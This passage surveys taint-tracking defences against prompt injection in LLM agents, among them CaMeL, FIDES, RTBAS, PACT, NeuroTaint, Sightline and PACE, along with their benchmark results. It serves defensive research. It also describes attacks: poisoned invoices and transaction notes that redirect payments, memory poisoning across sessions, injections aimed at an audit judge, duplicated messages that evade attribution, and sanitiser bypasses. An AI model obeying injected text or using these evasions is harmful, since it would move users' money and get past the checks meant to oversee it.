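Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's software for building agents. The released version attaches labels to content and passes them through tool calls automatically. According to Microsoft's documentation, the policies run before a sensitive tool does.

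### How CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning (Debenedetti et al., 2025), has one model write the whole plan before any untrusted data arrives. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes its three components. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, calls the tools and tracks every value.

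For the bank customer, the planning model might write something like this:

```
rows    = get_transactions()
review  = quarantined_model("Summarise these transactions", rows)
invoice = read_file("invoice.txt")
account = quarantined_model("Which account should be paid?", invoice)
amount  = quarantined_model("How much is due?", invoice)
send_money(account, amount)
show_user(review)
```

The stranger's message reaches only the quarantined model, through the second line. It could distort the summary the customer sees, but it can't add another call to `send_money`, because the interpreter runs only the calls in the program.

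A fixed plan doesn't protect the values inside it, so an attacker who controls the invoice still chooses `account`. CaMeL therefore attaches capabilities to every value. In this system, a capability records where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the tool's name, the arguments and their capabilities to a policy, a short Python function that returns "allow" or "deny". The bank's policy could reject any account number that came only from a file.

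*The LLMbda Calculus* models this design in a small formal programming language. In its e-mail example, the quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an untrusted message, and the address keeps its untrusted label when it reaches the `to` field. The paper also proves noninterference, which means that changing untrusted data cannot change any value that tests as trusted. The proof covers the formal language, so a real interpreter has this property only if it follows the same rules without bugs.

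FIDES chooses its next step as it goes and can reveal data when it needs to, whereas CaMeL's planning model has to write the program without seeing any data. Planning without the data makes the sequence of calls easier to protect but rules out some tasks. For example, the planning model can't write steps for AgentDojo's online TODO list because it hasn't seen the jobs on it.

The policy checks also come late in the plan. If a program pays two invoices and the policy rejects the second payment, the first has already gone through.

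*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) discusses ways to reduce the cost of using two models. One is to replace the quarantined model with an ordinary parser when the data has a fixed format. This also improves security, since a parser that reads the "amount" field can't follow instructions in the text. Another proposal is to put 100 receipts into one prompt and extract all the amounts together. That saves model calls, but a hidden instruction in one receipt could then change the amounts for the other 99. An accurate record of origins would have to list all 100 receipts as sources of every amount.

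Labels can also disappear when one agent gives work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that an agent running CaMeL can place text from a tool inside its natural-language instruction to a second agent. If the second agent trusts that instruction, it treats any attacker's text inside it as a command. The paper proposes Multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and data through separate arguments. Its interpreter doesn't allow tool output to influence the instruction.

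### A wrapper for strings

FIDES and CaMeL require developers to change how an agent plans. Munirathinam proposes a smaller addition to prompt-shield. A `TaintedString` would store text with a record of its origin that stayed attached when the program cut the text or joined it to another string. A check at the tool boundary would raise a `TaintViolation` error if an untrusted argument had not passed through a sanitiser. Munirathinam has not implemented the wrapper, so there are no results for it.

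The wrapper would work well for code that copies a web address straight from a tool result into a call. A program can also build a prompt from a `TaintedString` and keep the record attached, but the model returns a new string with no record. Marking every reply as untrusted would restore the link to the source, but it would also over-taint, as in the ordinary agent. If replies were left unmarked, the €900 transfer would go through. Munirathinam doesn't choose between these options in the sketch.

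The sketch also treats the user's input as untrusted, whereas FIDES and CaMeL treat it as trusted. Under Munirathinam's rule, a customer's direct request to pay €50 to a named account would raise an error unless a sanitiser had approved it. This rule may suit a public chatbot, but a personal assistant would need a different default.

### Analysis before deployment

A developer can also look for dangerous paths in an agent's code without running it. *TaintP2X*, by He, Wang and colleagues, does this for Python applications. It treats the model's output as the source, since an attacker may have influenced it through the prompt. The sinks are 236 functions that run code, open files, query databases or contact servers.

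TaintP2X traces data forwards from each model call and backwards from each sink, and keeps the paths where the two traces meet. A language model then reviews these paths and discards those where the developer fixed the whole prompt in advance or where a sanitiser seems to make the output safe. TaintP2X found 27 of 35 known vulnerabilities, while two earlier tools found 17 and 7, partly because they couldn't analyse many of the applications.

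He and colleagues also scanned 4,772 public code repositories. Tracing alone, without their extra step for finding developers' own model wrappers, flagged 218 paths, of which 79 were real flaws. The full system flagged 114, of which 78 were real. They report that the full system missed 4 of the real flaws among its candidates, but another row of their results lists 95 real flaws among the same number of candidates, which would mean it missed 17. Developers had confirmed 7 of the 40 flaws the team submitted.

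Two of the real flaws show how sanitisers fail. A component of the image-generation program ComfyUI checked model-written Python code for a list of banned functions before running it. The list included `open` but not `io.FileIO`, which can also write files. The coding tool gpt-engineer tried to keep a model's edits inside one folder by adding the folder's name to the start of every path, but a path containing `../../` still led outside it.

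Static analysis can find a missing or weak check before an attacker does, but it can't decide whether a particular payment should go ahead, because every working version of the bank agent has a path from the model's output to `send_money`. Deciding whether this account number came from the customer or a stranger requires labels during the run. Munirathinam calls run-time tracking formally weaker because it covers only the path the program takes, but that is the only path that matters for stopping an attack in progress.

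### What the guarantee covers

Under the strict sink rule, taint tracking guarantees that no consequential call runs if the model chose it after reading untrusted text or if any of its arguments came from such text. Ordinary code decides whether a call runs, so the guarantee holds however the attacker words the injection, provided that three assumptions are true.

The initial labels must be correct. In their tests, Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but an operator doesn't have a list of future attacks. Even carefully chosen labels can leave gaps. In one AgentDojo task, the customer asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions, found a large amount and changed the password. Costa and colleagues count this as safe because the amount was trusted. However, the sender of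 a payment chooses its amount, so although a number can't contain a written instruction, a stranger could trigger the password change by sending an unusual sum.

Missing labels are another risk. Narisetty and colleagues warn that FIDES, as deployed, treats unlabeled data as trusted. Treating it as untrusted would block more tasks, but the mistake would be visible. Costa and colleagues also mention that a system could mark a document as trusted after a prompt-injection classifier has passed it. The guarantee would then depend on the classifier's accuracy.

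Every consequential call must go through the check, a requirement that security engineers call complete mediation. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes ARM, a monitor that sits between the model and its tool servers. ARM offers the model the same tools as the real servers and intercepts every request. It can only check calls that pass through it, so if the agent can also run shell commands by another route, those commands go unchecked.

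The policy must also be right, because accurate labels can't determine whether a rule is acceptable. For example, P1* correctly enforces a rule that lets untrusted text choose the recipient of a payment. Whether that is acceptable depends on the bank.

Some leaks remain even when all three assumptions hold. For confidential data, Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which covers direct flows of data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent e-mails Alice if a secret balance is above €1,000 and Bob if it isn't. Neither message contains the balance, but anyone who sees which one was sent learns something about it. Blocking these implicit flows would mean forbidding almost any publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret. The proof also doesn't cover leaks through timing or the size of network messages.

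The policies also don't cover the agent's final answer, so they don't stop attacks like the hotel listing with hidden text. The agent's recommendation still carries an untrusted label, so Costa and colleagues suggest that the interface could block it or show a warning beside it.

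## Tracking influence through the language model itself

The join rule assumes that everything a model has read affects everything it writes afterwards, which is often false. Suppose the bank agent reads thirty transactions and then pays the customer's sister €50, using an account number the customer typed. It probably used none of the transactions. But no one can yet determine with certainty which inputs a model used, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls an open problem.

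### Too much taint and too little

The cautious rule blocks the payment to the sister, just as it blocked the real invoice.

A looser rule would mark a call as untrusted only if its arguments contain text copied from an untrusted source. That would let the sister's payment through, but it would miss a lot:

| What the description says | What the agent does | Does string matching catch it? |
|---|---|---|
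| Send €900 to a given account number | Sends €900 to that number | Yes |
| The same, with the amount and account number spelled out in words | Writes both in digits and sends the money | No |
| The same, in French, with the account number in digits | Sends €900 to that number | The account number, but not the amount |
| The rent payment failed, so please pay it again | Pays the landlord's saved account the usual rent | No |

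String matching can also raise false alarms, since an honest invoice might happen to be for €900 too.

The rent example is the hardest. A landlord could send it with a one-cent payment and collect the rent twice. The account number and the amount both come from the customer's own records, so no label on either would show anything wrong. In an ordinary program, the same thing would look like this:

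```
if "rent payment failed" in description:
    send_money(landlord, usual_rent)
```

This is an implicit flow, in which untrusted data determines whether an action happens but doesn't appear in it. In an explicit flow, the action contains the data, copied or reworded.

The standard remedy for implicit flows in programs is to keep a label for the current position in the program, called the program-counter label, and add the label of the `if` condition to everything inside the branch. *SPA* (2026) applies this to agents that write a plan before they act, which makes the branches visible to software. *The LLMbda Calculus* warns that without such a label, protection is weakest where an attacker can use control flow in place of data.

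When an agent chooses each step as it goes, its branching decisions happen inside the model, so taint tracking has no visible branches to follow. A defence can either assume that the model used everything in its context or estimate which parts it used.

### Keeping only the labels that mattered

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, proposed keeping only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. As Costa and colleagues describe the method, it finds the messages that influenced the answer, generates the answer again from those messages alone, and bases the new answer's label on theirs. For the sister's payment, the customer's request is enough to produce the call, so the system would discard the transactions, generate the same call again and label it T.

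Regenerating the answer without the stranger's message matters for security because the message then can't have shaped the answer's wording. If the system only dropped the labels, a wrong guess about influence would leave tainted output marked as trusted.

Siddiqui and colleagues built two versions of their method. One supplies the inputs as retrieved documents in the prompt, and the other looks up similar stored text as the model predicts each word. They compared these with a weak baseline that asks the model to predict the right label itself. In an agent setting, their method improved on the baseline in more than 85% of cases, but this figure doesn't measure how often the labels were correct.

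*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the method is too slow. Finding the smallest sufficient set of inputs can require trying every combination, and even the optimised version needs 16 to 64 extra model calls when there are four to six security levels. The paper also notes that the method labels the model's response but doesn't specify how labels pass into tool calls.

RTBAS replaces the search with a screener that makes one estimate before each step:

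1. The screener reads the conversation and picks out the passages that the next step depends on.
2. The software joins the labels of those passages.
3. It masks every passage whose label is more restrictive than the result.
4. The model chooses its next tool call from what remains.
5. If the joined label violates the tool's policy, the software asks the user to approve the call.

For the sister's payment, the screener should pick only the customer's request, so the software masks the descriptions and the payment goes through. For the invoice, the screener should pick the untrusted file. The joined label is then U. The stranger's message has the same label as the invoice, so it becomes visible again. The agent might well try to send the €900, but the customer would have to approve it.

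Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. The first is a language model that reads the conversation, divided into numbered regions, and lists the regions that matter. The second runs a small open model over the text and measures attention, which is roughly how strongly each output word draws on each input word. A small neural network then uses those measurements to decide whether each region matters, and it was right 81% of the time on test data.

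The RTBAS paper argues that a screener's mistakes can't compromise security. If the screener wrongly leaves out the stranger's message, the model never sees it, and if the screener wrongly includes it, the customer gets an unnecessary question. This is a good argument, and the design makes RTBAS safer than most systems that rely on estimates. But the argument has a gap, because the screener also reads the stranger's message, and an attacker who can manipulate the screener can influence which passages the model sees. If the agent has to pay an invoice that the software has masked, it might ask the customer for the account number, or it might invent one, which would carry the label T.

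The published pseudocode also generates the agent's reply to the user from the unmasked conversation, although the accompanying definitions require the masked one. This is probably a mistake, but anyone implementing the method should check it.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. In one further case, the injection was in text that the labels treated as the user's own. Compared with no defence, task completion under attack fell by less than 1% with the judge and 3% with the attention screener. Without an attack, it fell by 10% and 7.4%. The software skipped forbidden calls instead of asking the user to approve them, so a user who approved the right ones would have lost fewer tasks.

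RTBAS's results varied widely between applications. In the travel and office suites, it did slightly better than no defence. In Slack, where tasks often involve acting on the contents of a website, utility fell to 22% with the judge and 33% with the attention screener. A perfect screener wouldn't fix that, because the agent depends on untrusted text in those tasks.

Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 tasks involving private data, to see how often each method would bother the user. Asking before every call produced an unnecessary question in 11 tasks. The judge reduced this to 3 and the attention screener to 6, but each failed to ask in 4 tasks where it should have. The judge gave calls exactly the right labels 70.0% of the time and the attention screener 57.3%, barely better than the 56.7% from assuming that every call used every secret. The judge also more than doubled the number of tokens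 per banking task, from about 2,700 to 5,900.

### Labelling each argument separately

Suppose the customer asks the agent to e-mail a summary of the month's transactions to an accountant. The summary has to come from the transactions and the accountant's address from the customer. A rule that checks only the combined labels will either block this e-mail or allow one that sends the summary to a stranger.

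*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents PACT, which gives each argument a role and each role its own requirement. Recipients, web addresses and account numbers are targets. Other roles cover commands, credentials, content, object selection and settings that change a tool's behaviour. Untrusted text may fill a content argument but not a target, a command or a credential.

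PACT records every source that contributed to a value, along with a trust level. When the agent combines two values, the result keeps the sources of both and the lower of the two trust levels. This history has to persist from one tool call to the next, so that if the agent copies the stranger's account number into a note and reads the note back, the number does not appear to come from the customer. In a controlled test, removing this memory of earlier steps cut security from 100% to 80%. Removing the roles instead left security at 100% but cut utility to 40%.

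PACT would allow the e-mail to the accountant and block the €900 transfer. It would also block payment of the real invoice, because the supplier's account number is a target that came from a file. Its most detailed contracts allow an exception if a trusted procedure certifies the value for that one role, and a bank could do this by checking the account number against its list of saved payees. It is less clear how PACT would treat the amount, because none of its published rules mentions amounts of money, though paying €900 on a €90 invoice is as bad as paying the wrong person.

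Fan and colleagues present this as a remedy for FIDES and CaMeL, which they say judge each call as a whole. That is unfair to both, since FIDES labels arguments separately and CaMeL's policies receive each argument with its own record of origin. With CaMeL, a bank could already write a rule about the recipient alone. PACT adds a standard set of roles and a way to assign them automatically.

With perfect labels, PACT made no errors in 17 scenarios that its developers designed around this problem. In a test on AgentDojo, software wrote the contracts and inferred the origins. It first looked for exact matches, then applied rules for common transformations, then asked a language model about any argument that was still unclear.

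| Agent model | Successful attacks with no defence (of 27) | Utility: no defence | Utility: CaMeL | Utility: PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 2 | 20.6% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Qwen-plus | 3 | 60.8% | 29.9% | 45.4% |
| Qwen-max | 1 | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3 | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% |

PACT's utility is consistently higher than CaMeL's, by 7 to 16 percentage points. The evidence on security is thin because at most three of the 27 attacks worked on any undefended model. PACT's 100% security therefore means that, on each model, it stopped one to three attacks that would otherwise have worked. With no successes in 27 attempts, the true attack success rate could still be about 12%. Fan and colleagues also give PACT's security on the first two models as 100% in one place and 96.3% in another, a difference of one attack.

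On 20 real MCP tools, the software assigned the right role 87.1% of the time and the right origin 77.4% of the time. PACT's guarantee holds only when each origin is labeled correctly or as less trusted than it should be. The software uses a less trusted label when its confidence is low, but a wrong label assigned with high confidence could still let a stranger's account number through.

PACT would also fail to stop the attack in the rent example, even with perfect labels. Fan and colleagues' guarantee excludes attacks in which the agent calls a dangerous tool with trusted values, such as a second rent payment to the landlord's saved account.

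*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) argues that defences shouldn't try to forbid influence itself. If a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, the search result must influence the next call, because it contains the file's identifier. A request in the same result to send a copy to someone else goes beyond what the user asked for. The paper's system, SARA, records which actions outside text has suggested, and authorises a call only on the basis of the user's request and the results of earlier authorised calls. A stranger's account number doesn't become acceptable because it appears again later in the run. Attack success stayed at or below 0.63% in the four main test settings. But SARA relies on language models to make these judgements, and its developers count any call that it wrongly allows as a failure of the defence.

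### Taint carried through memory

SARA also clears its records at the end of each task, but many agents now keep notes between tasks. Suppose the stranger writes in the description that a supplier has changed banks and gives a new account number. On Monday, the agent reviews the transactions and saves a note with that number. On Friday, the customer asks it to pay the supplier. The agent reads its own note and pays the stranger. Nothing it read on Friday came directly from outside, so a system that starts each session with clean labels would not flag the payment.

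As in FIDES, the remedy is to store the label with the note. When an agent retrieves a note, *SPA* joins the stored label with the program-counter label. But a permanent label makes any over-tainting permanent too. For example, if the agent keeps one running summary of the customer's finances, one poisoned row marks the whole summary as untrusted from then on. Separate notes with separate labels limit the damage, as long as the agent doesn't merge them.

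### NeuroTaint reconstructs flows after the run

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system that examines the log of a finished run rather than checking each call before it happens. It tries to determine which untrusted source influenced which action. NeuroTaint builds a graph of tool calls and memory operations and saves it between sessions, so it could connect Friday's payment to Monday's transactions.

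For explicit flows, NeuroTaint makes four checks, starting with the one that needs the least computation. It first looks for a unique random code that it added to the tool result, then for overlapping text. Next, it compares meaning using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. Finally, it repeats that comparison with the source cut into pieces, because a one-line injection hardly affects the overall meaning of a long web page.

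If these find nothing, NeuroTaint tests for an implicit flow. It replaces the suspect source with a neutral message such as "No relevant information found" and has a language model judge whether the agent would still have made the same call. For the second rent payment, the answer should be no, which would identify the landlord's description as the cause.

No existing benchmark labelled this kind of flow, so Cai and colleagues wrote TaintBench, which has 20 scenarios for each of 20 agent frameworks, 400 in total. Untrusted content is meant to reach or influence a sensitive action in only half of the scenarios, but most of the others also include both an untrusted source and a sensitive action. GPT-4.1-mini served as the agent. Each scenario ran five times, and the majority result counted.

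| System | Flows found (of 200) | False alarms (of 200) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| FIDES | 108 | 106 | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.522 |

Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses involved repeated paraphrase or content retrieved from memory. The other three were implicit flows; it found 37 of the 40.

### Whether FIDES is a fair comparison

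FIDES's score is suspiciously low. A program that flagged all 400 scenarios would get an F1 of 0.667. Because FIDES uses a rule that taints too much, it should have many false alarms but very few misses, yet it missed 92 flows.

FIDES's recall was only 54% partly because it flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which account for 40 of its misses. The most likely cause is that the software wasn't properly connected to them. Without those four frameworks, its recall rises to 67.5%.

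Cai and colleagues also seem to have tested a version of FIDES with a weaker rule than the published one. They say FIDES misses a poisoned search result that redirects the agent to a different tool, because the call need not contain any of the result's text. But in Costa and colleagues' design, the choice of tool carries the label of everything the model has read. The published system would either hide the search result from the model or label the redirected call U. The tested version caught only 17 of the 40 implicit flows, and 5 of the 30 that crossed sessions or agents, even though Costa and colleagues specify labels for stored data.

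FIDES was also built to block dangerous calls, not to explain them afterwards. A cautious enforcement system should block a call when a source and a sink appear in the same run, even if nothing has passed between them, but TaintBench counts that as an error. The two systems performed almost the same on InjecAgent, where the task is to recognise unsafe actions, with F1 scores of 0.993 for FIDES and 0.994 for NeuroTaint on the basic version. They tied at 0.760 on 79 cases from ToolEmu, another safety benchmark.

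The comparison is more useful as a measure of over-tainting. In 140 scenarios, a source and a sink both appeared but no influence was intended. FIDES flagged 94 of them and NeuroTaint flagged 1. However, this result too comes from a benchmark that suits NeuroTaint. TaintBench sorts its positive scenarios by the kind of evidence needed to find them, and these categories match NeuroTaint's stages. They include 15 cases for the random code.

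NeuroTaint's recall on TaintBench also depends on the agent. With Claude Opus 4.6, it fell to 0.547, apparently because the stronger model ignored many of the injections. The benchmark labels each scenario by its intended behavior, so an attack the agent refuses can count as a missed flow. In their survey of the field, *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list the NeuroTaint and FIDES papers as not yet peer-reviewed and advise readers to give less weight to conclusions in this area.

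### How an attacker could mislead the audit

NeuroTaint's judge receives the original conversation, including the injection. An attacker could add a sentence to the injection claiming that the customer always pays the rent twice in March, hoping the judge will conclude that the agent would have paid anyway. None of TaintBench's thirteen scenario families targets the judge, so it isn't known how often this would work.

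An attacker might evade NeuroTaint by repeating a message, even if the judge makes no mistakes, because NeuroTaint neutralises one source at a time. If the same false message about the rent appears in a transaction description and in a file, removing either one leaves the other in place. In both tests, the correct answer is that the agent would still have paid, so NeuroTaint attributes the payment to neither source. Neutralising all the untrusted sources together would reveal the influence, but not which source was responsible.

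Even a perfect audit comes too late to stop the payment, but it can help the operator find the poisoned description after an agent calls a honeypot tool. An audit that takes about a quarter of a second per step could narrow the search, and the bank could quarantine the source before other customers' agents read it.

### Sightline and a calibrated miss rate

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates which parts of the prompt the output used in a single model call. It also tries to state in advance how often these estimates will be wrong.

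Xu and colleagues first show why some earlier signals fail. *GIF* (2026) measures how much small changes to a passage would shift the probabilities of the model's output. Xu and colleagues prove that this signal shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to its answer. If the bank agent gives a 99.99% probability to paying the rent, small changes to the description barely shift that probability, even though a different description would have reversed the decision. Testing a passage's influence by removing it fails when the prompt contains a second copy, as in the repeated rent message.

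Sightline measures attention instead. It runs the recorded prompt and output through the model once and measures how much weight each passage received from each attention head, one of the many small components that relate parts of the text to each other. Models often attend to text without using it, so Sightline uses a simple classifier, trained on labelled examples, to identify which attention patterns indicate use.

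The threshold comes from a method called conformal prediction. Suppose the developers want to miss at most 1% of real flows and have 1,000 groups of related software projects for calibration. They draw one real flow from each group, score them, and take the tenth-lowest score as the threshold. Sightline then drops the label of any passage that scores below it. If new calls resemble the calibration calls, a randomly drawn real flow will fall below the threshold at most 1% of the time.

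Xu and colleagues tested Sightline on 2,842 model calls from open-source programs it hadn't seen in training, using four open models. A panel of three language models judged which inputs each output had used. With its threshold set for a 1% miss rate, Sightline removed 43.9% to 65.6% of the unnecessary labels. The RTBAS attention screener, retrained on the same data and held to the same miss rate, removed 14.7% to 29.4%. GIF removed at most 12.1%. Sightline took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call.

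The overall reduction was smaller than these percentages because only 12% to 14% of the inputs in the test programs were unnecessary. Sightline dropped roughly 6 to 9 of every 100 labels. An agent's long history probably contains more irrelevant text than a typical prompt template. In a separate test on an agent, Sightline removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and no attack call got past a policy that blocks untrusted actions.

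The 1% figure is an average over ordinary calls, so it may not hold for text written by an attacker. Xu and colleagues prove that a passage can determine a model's output while the model's attention to it is almost zero. They found no such case in their data, but no one had been trying to create one. Repeated attempts also improve an attacker's odds. If every real flow had an independent 1% chance of being missed, and a stranger sent a hundred messages that all influenced an agent, the labels would miss at least one with a probability of 63%.

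A missed flow is dangerous because Sightline drops the label after the model has already used the text. A system could instead mask whatever Sightline prunes and run the model again, as RTBAS does. This would require a second model call, but a miss would then usually deprive the agent of some information it needed rather than hide the stranger's influence on a payment.

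## Security, cost and remaining gaps of taint tracking in tests

Systems that use taint labels to decide which tool calls to block have stopped nearly every attack in their developers' tests, but they also stop a lot of legitimate work. When other teams have tested the same systems, they have usually found that more legitimate work is blocked and sometimes that fewer attacks are stopped.

### CaMeL and FIDES on AgentDojo

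CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack covered by its threat model succeeded. It used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, according to Narisetty and colleagues, who collected these figures from the CaMeL paper.

When Ji and colleagues ran CaMeL with GPT-4o, average attack success fell from 15.6% to 1.2% on AgentDojo and from 31.0% to 7.2% on Agent Security Bench. But they disabled every part of CaMeL that needs manual configuration, which probably included its security policies, so their result is better evidence about fixing the plan in advance than about checking labels. CaMeL also lost more utility than most of the other defences they tested, because the agent can't change its plan after seeing what a tool returns.

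Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with two models. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack. Each application counts equally in the averages.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no defence | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4o, labels and policy checks only | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
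| GPT-4o, FIDES | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |
| o1, no defence | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% | 84.0% |
| o1, FIDES | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% | 60.8% |
| Share of tasks that are data independent | 95.0% | 90.0% | 56.2% | 57.1% | 74.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES with GPT-4o completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent subject to the same policy checks. Compared with an agent with no defence, FIDES has a task completion rate that is 34 percentage points lower with GPT-4o and 23 points lower with o1.

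The last row of the table is roughly the most that FIDES should achieve under these policies, because it can plan data-independent tasks without reading untrusted text. In office work and travel, FIDES is well below that limit, mostly because the model handles hidden variables badly, so a better model should help. In banking, o1 has reached the limit. Many of the remaining banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policies forbid.

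Some of the completed tasks were lucky guesses. In one, the agent had to find the price of a New Year's gift. A version of the agent that couldn't read the transaction descriptions picked the only payment dated 1 January and got it right.

In the security test, the attacker knew which tools the agent had. Under AgentDojo's scoring, 160 attacks succeeded against the undefended GPT-4o agent and 3 against FIDES. Costa and colleagues then removed cases by hand, which left 152 and 0. Some of the removed cases were clearly scoring errors, such as calls that the policy had blocked. Others were actions that the policy allowed or false statements in the agent's answer, which a user might well consider attacks. The basic agent with policy checks also reached zero. The checks therefore provide the security, and hiding untrusted text mainly recovers some of the lost utility.

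### How often a person has to approve an action

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that comparisons with an undefended agent that acts freely are unfair, because products such as GitHub Copilot already ask the user before doing anything consequential. They propose measuring the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals, and the total number of approvals across all completed tasks.

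PRUDENTIA is an extension of FIDES in which the model has access to the labels and policies. Before revealing hidden text, the model must explain why it needs to and list the calls it will make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse text. If an e-mail lists ten tasks, one endorsement lets the agent do all ten, while FIDES would need ten approvals.

With GPT-5 on AgentDojo, the results were:

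| Agent | Tasks completed, any number of approvals | Total approvals | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 72.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| Labels and policy checks only | 72.3% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

PRUDENTIA needed about one approval for every 11 completed tasks, while the agent that always asks needed about three approvals for every four. This is the best convenience argument for taint tracking, because labels let the software skip questions that a cautious product would ask.

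The improvement depends on the model. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA needed 23.8 approvals, compared with 7.8 for FIDES, and completed fewer tasks without approval than FIDES did. It also cost 3.9 to 6.3 cents per task with GPT-4o, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 cents for labels and policy checks alone. Kolluri and colleagues hadn't tried to reduce the cost.

A bigger weakness is that the AgentDojo runs contained no attacks. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would catch any harmful request, but endorsement makes that harder. If the e-mail with ten jobs contains a hidden eleventh, a single click makes all eleven trusted. If each job needed its own approval, the person would at least see the strange eleventh request separately.

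PRUDENTIA was tested against attacks on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser. The attacks diverted the undefended agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and website. PRUDENTIA resisted all of them and needed no approvals. However, the only user tasks were to upvote a post or comment on it, so the agent never had to read what strangers had written.

### PACE checks influence and authority separately

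Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, present a system that makes two checks just before each tool call runs.

PACE's path check uses a graph that records what data the agent has handled, where it came from and which calls used it. If a path leads from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe action, PACE looks for the least disruptive way to break it, usually by blocking the call. The graph contains only paths that are visible from outside the model. PACE links a value to its source by matching it against known values, so the link can be lost if the model rewords the value.

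The authority check turns the user's request into permissions with limits on purpose, resources, arguments, budget and time, and refuses any call whose effects exceed them. It also checks the recorded origins of the data when a rule requires them. If the bank customer asked the agent only to review the transactions, the permissions would not cover any payment and the €900 transfer should fail. If the customer also asked the agent to pay an invoice, the outcome would depend on how precisely the permission identified the payee.

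Li and colleagues compared PACE with existing defences on eight benchmarks, using GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-27B. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons, each covering one group of attacks on one model, and tied for lowest in 14. The defences that beat it in the other three completed far fewer tasks. PACE's utility was never more than three percentage points below the undefended agent's. Its weakest result in the main comparison was on the enhanced version of InjecAgent with GPT-5.6 Luna, where 30.8% of attacks succeeded, down from 50.5%.

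PACE's guarantee applies to PACE-C, in which the final action has to preserve the cut and pass the authority check. All the experiments used PACE-P, which the guarantee does not cover. PACE-P can restore a call that the path check blocked if the authority check accepts it. It can also repair a call and run it without checking the repaired version. Untrusted data may therefore still influence an action that PACE-P allows.

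An experiment with Qwen on a smaller set of cases shows why the developers wanted that option:

| Configuration | AgentDojo: attacks succeeding | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeding | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Path check only | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Authority check only | 0.0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
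| Complete PACE-P | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 33.3% |

The path check is the part of PACE that most resembles taint tracking, and on its own it made the agent almost useless. On AgentDyn, it over-tainted heavily and proposed a cut for 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls. Li and colleagues attribute most of the security to the authority check and acknowledge that the full combination shows no security benefit of its own. PACE is therefore better evidence for checking what the user authorised than for blocking calls because of influence alone.

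The table also shows that PACE halved the number of completed tasks on these AgentDyn cases, so the three-point utility loss may not hold in general. Li and colleagues note that the smaller set has a different mix of tasks. An operator can't tell in advance which mix its users' tasks will resemble.

Li and colleagues also ran a small adaptive search, with up to 50 attempts on each of 30 AgentDojo cases in which the attacker wanted something the user hadn't authorised. The search succeeded in 21 cases against the undefended agent and in none against PACE-P, although the true success rate against PACE-P could still be as high as 11.4%. The search used one model and three applications, and it left out the hardest cases for PACE, in which the attacker's goal falls within what the user authorised.

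### Whether the results hold on open-ended tasks

AgentDyn is a benchmark of dynamic, open-ended tasks, which should be difficult for a system that commits to a plan at the start. According to Narisetty and colleagues, its developers re-tested Progent, CaMeL and a defence called DRIFT, and found that the defences blocked too much and that suitable policies were hard to assign to realistic tasks.

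The table shows results from Li and colleagues' own runs on AgentDyn. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed, with the success rate of the worst group of attacks in brackets.

| Defence | Qwen-3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% (32.5%) | 65.0% (19.5%) | 74.8% (19.5%) |
| CaMeL | 0.0% (0.0%) | 3.8% (5.5%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |
| DRIFT | 29.8% (0.6%) | 13.4% (2.8%) | 14.6% (4.5%) |
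| PACE-P | 60.5% (0.0%) | 63.6% (0.1%) | 73.6% (0.0%) |

CaMeL's zeros for attack success mean very little here, because an agent that can't complete any task is unlikely to complete the attacker's either.

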